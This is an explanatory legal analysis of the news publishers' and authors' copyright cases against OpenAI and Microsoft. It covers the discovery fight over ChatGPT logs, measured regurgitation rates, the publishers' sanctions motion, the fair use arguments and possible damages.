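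OpenAI removed names, contact details and identifying numbers from the sample before handing it over. It warned that the sample would still contain private material, such as a user's account of their finances or immigration status. In a letter to the court, it said that nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a confidentiality order, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reported. The confidentiality order in this case bars the lawyers and experts from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially. OpenAI says it also set access controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. In a letter opposing reconsideration, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a "pretext" for withholding evidence.

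In early December, Wang declined to reconsider her order and extended it to the Class Plaintiffs. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case in which an appeals court expressed concern for the privacy of hundreds of innocent people caught on wiretaps. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

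OpenAI had already produced a version of the sample on 15 December, with more than 19 billion redactions. At a January hearing, Wang called it "unusable" and asked how OpenAI's redaction software could have made over a thousand deletions per log. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say some of the remaining redactions cover their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to find chats about them.

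### The 88 million earlier logs

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million pre-filter logs. These appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had assembled for its own research. OpenAI had the larger collection by June 2023, with identifying details already removed.

These logs predate the filter, so they are the better place to look for memorised text, but they contain no answers that drew on web searches. OpenAI had opposed producing them as incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026 it told the News Plaintiffs that the 78 million chats had been available for inspection since April 2025. The publishers say that if that is true, OpenAI either didn't realise it had produced them or concealed the fact.

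### The Times's own chats

OpenAI also asked for the Times's logs from ChatExplorer, an internal tool through which the newspaper's staff use OpenAI's models. OpenAI wanted the logs to rebut the claim that its models harm journalism. The Times invoked reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential work, and Wang refused to order the newspaper to hand over the logs. OpenAI's objection to that ruling was still pending before Stein in December 2025. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how much it used the models.

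OpenAI contrasts this with the 20 million conversations, arguing that the Times chose to sue and kept its own chats private, while people outside the case had theirs handed over. The comparison has some force, since some of those people may be journalists too. But while the ChatExplorer logs can show that the models are useful to a newspaper, it takes the public's conversations to show how often the public receives the newspaper's articles.

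### What the conversations contained

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million chats for the News Plaintiffs' asserted works and found 24 instances of word-for-word regurgitation, or 1.2 per million chats. Even if the sample is representative, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per million, because 24 instances are too few for a precise estimate.

OpenAI says in its summary judgment brief that the News Plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates. The last two columns convert the brief's percentages.

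| Expert for | Share of conversations | Per million | Equivalent in 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 | 24 |
| The Times and Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 1.1 | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The Intercept's expert's rate works out to 0.4 of a conversation in the 20 million sample, so it must come from a larger set. Adding the 88 million earlier logs makes 108 million chats, and two cases in 108 million would round to the same percentage. If each plaintiff's expert searched only for that plaintiff's articles, the four rates can be added, which gives about 1.4 per million, close to OpenAI's result.

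If the experts searched all 108 million chats to find the 68 regurgitations alleged in their opening reports, the combined rate would be about 0.6 per million. That would be surprisingly low, since most of those chats predate the filter and should contain more copying than later ones. But the experts may have used different definitions or searched only part of the older logs, so the combined figure is less informative than the 24.

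OpenAI says the copied passages were also short, the longest being 29 and 43 words, or a sentence or two of a news story. For the authors' books, it says at most 14 of 20 million conversations (0.00007 percent) contained copied text, usually a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

I would take these counts as good evidence that word-for-word copying is rare in the chats the experts searched.

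They provide much less information about answers that closely paraphrase an article, especially answers produced after a web search. They also exclude Microsoft's Copilot, whose logs the News Plaintiffs have requested separately.

### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled this evidence. They sought nothing against Microsoft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They made three main accusations in their motion.

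The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say it compressed tens of billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, erased billions that users had deleted or chosen not to save, and destroyed nearly all its API logs. They say the deletions continued after Wang's order of May 2025. In February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. But compressing a chat does not destroy it, and OpenAI produced its sample of 20 million chats by unpacking compressed ones. The erased logs are the more serious loss, because OpenAI says it cannot recover them.

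The second accusation concerns the sample. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The News Plaintiffs say these replacements made up 10 percent of the sample, though the two figures they give add up to closer to 9 percent. They also say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

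Finally, they say OpenAI hid its ability to search the logs. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. Wang later found that Monaco had been poorly prepared for his first deposition and ordered him to testify again. According to the motion, he admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search logs and had built tools to do so for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. Much of this testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion.

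The News Plaintiffs want the court to:

1. bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample for any purpose;
2. find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work and use of it in grounding;
3. bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
4. tell the jury about these findings and that they are binding;
5. make OpenAI pay their legal and expert costs for obtaining the evidence.

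They would still like to use the sample themselves, to show how ChatGPT works.

OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. OpenAI argued that the publishers' accusations rested on routine discovery practices and a distorted account of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

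OpenAI gave more detailed answers in its earlier filings. It says the parties agreed to use a sample because nobody could search the compressed archive directly. It told the court that the 78 million chats were copied from the same body of conversations as the sample, so the publishers had not missed a new source of evidence. It also said Project Giraffe was designed to answer a different question from the publishers', though it conceded that the two were closely related. It says the deletion of chats respected users' choices.

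Searching 78 million prepared chats does differ from searching an archive of billions, as OpenAI argues. But that distinction is harder to reconcile with Monaco's declaration that OpenAI lacked a tool to search even a large set of chats it had already unpacked. Whether that statement was a falsehood or a narrow reading of the question depends largely on testimony the public cannot see.

### What a ruling would do to the figures

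Wang put off earlier requests for sanctions in March and April 2026. The July motion was apparently still undecided in late November. OpenAI's chronology of the case lists no ruling on it, though the company would have little reason to include a ruling against it.

If the court denies the motion, OpenAI can keep using its regurgitation figure of 24 in 20 million chats, and the News Plaintiffs can still attack the sample. The replaced chats alone probably wouldn't change the result much. Even if OpenAI replaced two million, the originals would have to contain regurgitation at about ten times the usual rate to double the count. The chats that were never eligible for the sample are a bigger unknown. If, for illustration, they made up a tenth of all chats and contained regurgitation ten times as often, the overall rate would rise from 1.2 to about 2.3 per million. An award of costs alone would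 not change any of these figures.

A ban on using the sample would deprive OpenAI of its best figure for ordinary use, and would probably prevent it from citing the rates that the publishers' experts calculated from the same chats. OpenAI could still use the older logs and tests with specially written prompts, but neither shows how often people receive news text from the later product, which has a filter and web searches.

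The News Plaintiffs want the court to go much further and treat substantial and systematic regurgitation as established, whatever the experts counted. None of the published rates supports that description of word-for-word copying, so the publishers' argument depends on what the missing logs would have shown. Under the federal rules, a judge can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party responsible intended to deprive its opponent of it. The News Plaintiffs also rely on rules against disobeying court orders, which don't always require proof of intent and may give them an easier route.

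## The arguments over fair use

OpenAI, Microsoft, the News Plaintiffs and the Class Plaintiffs all asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, and opposed one another's motions on 23 October. OpenAI wants him to rule that pretraining and Browse were both fair use. Microsoft wants judgment on every claim against it. The News Plaintiffs want him to reject the fair use defence and find the companies liable. According to PPC Land, they are waiting for him to decide the sanctions motion before they seek judgment on OpenAI's web lookups and outputs. Both defendants asked for oral argument. Stein had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

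### Three earlier rulings on AI training

OpenAI relies heavily on two California decisions from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, but he refused to excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. The company later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in most cases, because a model could flood the market with competing work. Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the other side (2026).

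The trial court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reached the opposite result. Ross trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. The Delaware court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The appeals court, the Third Circuit, heard the case in June 2026. According to PayAuthors, it had ruled by 23 October, when OpenAI tried to distinguish its own case from the decision, so the ruling presumably went at least partly against Ross.

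None of these decisions binds Stein, who must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. According to Axios, the Times also says the California authors never showed that AI outputs competed with their work.

### The purpose of training

On the first factor, OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that newspapers write articles for people to read, whereas it copied them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The News Plaintiffs reply that the copying serves the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI says the plaintiffs are confusing pretraining with Browse, and that ChatGPT can discuss current news only because of Browse.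 This answer is good for current news but weaker for recipes, product reviews and the background to older events, which a model can often supply from its training alone.

OpenAI adds that the publishers themselves use its models. This may not help its defense much. SDNY Blog reported that Wang once refused to order the Times to produce evidence of its own AI use, because fair use depends on what the defendant did with the works.

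The plaintiffs also rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Warhol had based a series of portraits on a photograph of the musician Prince, and his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The photographer also licensed her pictures of Prince to magazines. Because the two uses had much the same purpose, the Court held that the foundation needed a separate justification for copying her photograph and didn't have one. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI and Microsoft also lack such a justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise. The authors make the same argument about books.

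In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Microsoft argues that a model needs a huge and varied body of text. By late 2024, the largest disclosed training sets contained about 18 trillion tokens, which are short words or parts of words. The underlying disagreement is over whether a company must justify copying each work or only the collection as a whole. Google had to scan a particular book to make that book searchable, but a language model would probably work about as well without any one newspaper. If Stein considers each work separately, the plaintiffs have the better argument.

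The authors have more direct evidence of what OpenAI intended. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired to improve its models' writing. In a 2025 tweet, posted while George R. R. Martin was suing the company, Gogineni called it his "research mission" to get OpenAI's models to finish Martin's fantasy series. Chhabria had said that the first factor would favour authors if a company designed its model to produce competing books. One employee's tweet is weak evidence of why OpenAI trained a general-purpose model, but it makes it harder for the company to maintain that it has no interest in replacing authors.

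### The works and the amount copied

The second and third factors will probably matter less. On the second factor, OpenAI says the articles are mostly factual and points to a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. An investigation or an opinion column contains far more protected expression than a list of snow totals, and a novel contains more still. On the third factor, the plaintiffs stress that OpenAI copied whole works. OpenAI replies that the amount of text the public can see is what matters.

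### Whether readers are leaving

Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, used data on individual internet users to test whether people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites less. He found no effect for the Times, the Daily News papers or Ziff Davis. He had too little user data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts criticised his study but did not produce one of their own.

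OpenAI also points out that the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025. PPC Land reports that the newspaper's digital advertising revenue rose 20.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Ziff Davis, which depends more on advertising, grew 3.5 percent in 2025, then wrote down its health business by $54.8 million in August 2026 as advertising revenue fell. It is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed.

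The publishers' best figures come from Microsoft, which recorded that people clicked through to Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis pages less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results. The size of the drop is redacted in the public filings. These figures don't contradict Goldfarb, who studied ChatGPT. Even for Copilot, clicks could fall sharply without a visible effect on a site's total traffic if few people used it to find news.

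The publishers also cite Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI scraped 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google. OpenAI evidently sends websites very little traffic, but the ratio also rises when a company crawls more pages, even if publishers lose no readers.

Perhaps the most damaging document is a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). This was an opinion rather than a measurement, and he did not specify whether the products replace the publishers' writing or only the facts in it. The difference matters because OpenAI says copyright does not recognise losing readers to another source of facts as a harm.

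The burden of proof may therefore matter a great deal. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), which concerned free digital copies of books, the Second Circuit required the defendant to prove that its use did not harm the market. It also let judges draw logical inferences without sales data. Microsoft cites *Kadrey* to argue that plaintiffs must answer a defendant's evidence with their own. Even under the Second Circuit's rule, the publishers' lack of a traffic study to answer Goldfarb's is a real weakness in their case.

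### How far *Google Books* helps OpenAI

OpenAI's most important precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit's 2015 decision on Google Books. Google had scanned about 20 million books so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court held that this was fair use even if authors lost some sales. A reader who wanted only a historical fact might find it in a snippet and not buy the book, but the author had no right to that sale because copyright does not protect facts. This reasoning helps OpenAI considerably when ChatGPT reports a fact in its own words. It would also make Turley's message much weaker evidence if he meant that people now go to ChatGPT for facts.

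OpenAI's numerical comparison is less convincing. The company says the publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4 percent of an article on average, whereas the authors' researchers in *Google Books* could obtain 16 percent of a book. But the 16 percent was a maximum, made up of scattered fragments that took a great deal of work to collect. The 4.4 percent is an average, so the experts may have extracted long continuous passages from a few articles.

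The average excludes articles from which the experts extracted no text. Including them would help OpenAI. The experts extracted text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, so the average across all of them would be only about 0.1 percent. A better reason to doubt that the Google Books precedent applies is that Google's snippets directed people to books, whereas ChatGPT writes new text that could compete with the works it was trained on.

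### Market dilution

Under the market dilution theory Chhabria set out in *Kadrey*, cheap machine-written text can damage the market for the originals without copying any of their sentences. Using OpenAI's published prices, the News Plaintiffs calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate, or less than a cent each. They say Prism News runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. The authors cite research that found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books. In response, Microsoft cites testimony from one of the authors, the playwright David Henry Hwang, that he did not believe the models were hurting the market for his plays.

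The US government rejects the theory. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), docketed on 1 September, argues that training and output are separate uses, and that training alone reveals nothing to the public. It argues that even competing output causes no relevant harm unless it is substantially similar to a protected work. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the statement argues that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published. The authors reject a similar comparison in *Bartz* because a model, unlike a child learning to write, can produce unlimited text at almost no cost. Stein does not have to follow the government's view.

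The plaintiffs' argument about justification makes market dilution harder to prove. If the models would have been just as capable without their works, large amounts of cheap text would probably have appeared anyway, and the copying did not cause the dilution. The authors can answer that good prose improved the models' writing in particular. But they then need evidence that the improvement came from copyrighted books rather than from good writing in general, and their public brief is heavily redacted on this point.

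### The market for licences

The plaintiffs say OpenAI also deprived them of licence fees. The authors count more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content providers and AI companies, and say the industry has spent well over $1 billion on books. The Times has sued three AI companies and licenses its work to a fourth, Amazon.

Microsoft objects that this reasoning is circular, since anyone who relies on fair use has, by definition, not paid a fee. The Second Circuit has ruled both ways on lost fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), it counted them against a company that had photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a way to sell photocopying licences. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a case about a searchable database of scanned books, it held that lost fees from a transformative use did not count. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count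 lost fees for AI training.

The licensing argument therefore depends largely on the first factor. The Amazon deal will matter little if Stein finds training transformative, but otherwise it will help the Times show that a market already exists. The Justice Department notes that AI companies can still pay for access to live or paywalled articles even if training is free. It also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford training fees.

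### Browse and the robots.txt licence

Browse makes its own copies, so it needs a separate defence. OpenAI says Browse copies pages only to extract facts, and compares this to cases in which software companies lawfully copied a rival's program to learn how it worked. The News Plaintiffs reply that Browse delivers news to readers, just as their articles do.

The publishers' argument is stronger for ChatGPT's Browse feature than for pretraining, because Browse can fetch today's reporting. For pretraining, OpenAI says that more than 95 percent of the Times's asserted works predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, so learning from them should not reduce demand for today's reporting.

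The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes a similar distinction. On 29 October it asked to file a brief supporting neither party. It considers training likely to be fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If Stein agreed, OpenAI could keep its models but might have to license publishers' pages for use in answers.

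As a fallback, OpenAI says the publishers gave it an implied licence. In March 2023 it announced the name of its browsing crawler and explained how to block the crawler with two lines in a robots.txt file. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the crawler. OpenAI says it could infer consent until then, and relies on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 Nevada decision in Google's favour. The News Plaintiffs answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

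The Times clearly objected to the copying when it sued in December 2023, so any implied licence could hardly have lasted beyond then. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* in 2013, another Manhattan judge rejected a news-monitoring service's similar argument that a publisher permits copying if it doesn't block a crawler. OpenAI says that judge wrongly assumed robots.txt could only admit or exclude all crawlers, and that publishers can block each of OpenAI's crawlers by name. This makes OpenAI's case somewhat stronger than Meltwater's, but failing to block a crawler is still weak evidence that a publisher agreed to the copying.

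### Pirated books and Microsoft's role

The authors treat the LibGen downloads as a use separate from training. They argue that OpenAI infringed as soon as it took a book it could have bought, whatever it did with the book afterwards. Alsup said much the same about Anthropic's library, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training. The authors say OpenAI also used the books for other purposes, which would make the case more like *Bartz*, but the details are redacted. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports OpenAI on training and would consider the pirated sources under the fourth factor, as part of market harm. If Stein agrees with the authors that the downloads are a separate use, OpenAI could win on training and still owe damages for the downloads.

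Microsoft argues that fair use does not depend on where a copy came from, and also says it played no part in the LibGen downloads. Microsoft gave OpenAI parts of Bing's index, and the authors' expert claims to have found 8 of their works in an earlier portion and 24 in a later one. The authors also want Microsoft held vicariously liable, arguing that it could supervise OpenAI and profited from the copying.

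In the news cases, Microsoft argues that publishers could have opted out of grounding and have no evidence that its product replaces their work, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). The publishers' obvious reply is to point to the hidden click-through figures. Microsoft does accept that a ruling in favour of training would not make every product built on a language model lawful.

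### Damages per article or per issue

If the fair use defence fails, the damages will depend heavily on what counts as one work. Owners who registered their copyrights in time can claim statutory damages, which require no proof of financial loss and normally start at $750 per work. The News Plaintiffs want an award for each article, which OpenAI opposes. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a daily newspaper is arguably a compilation. The Times can answer that it also publishes its articles individually online, though this argument is weaker for articles from the print era.

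The following illustration applies the $750 minimum to the Times's asserted articles, which span 1928 to 2024.

| Method of counting | Number of works | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One award per article | 6,030,928 | About $4.5 billion |
| One award per daily issue over 97 years | About 35,400 | About $27 million |

The actual figure could be lower under either method if OpenAI's challenges to ownership and registration succeed. It could also be much higher, since a court may award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.
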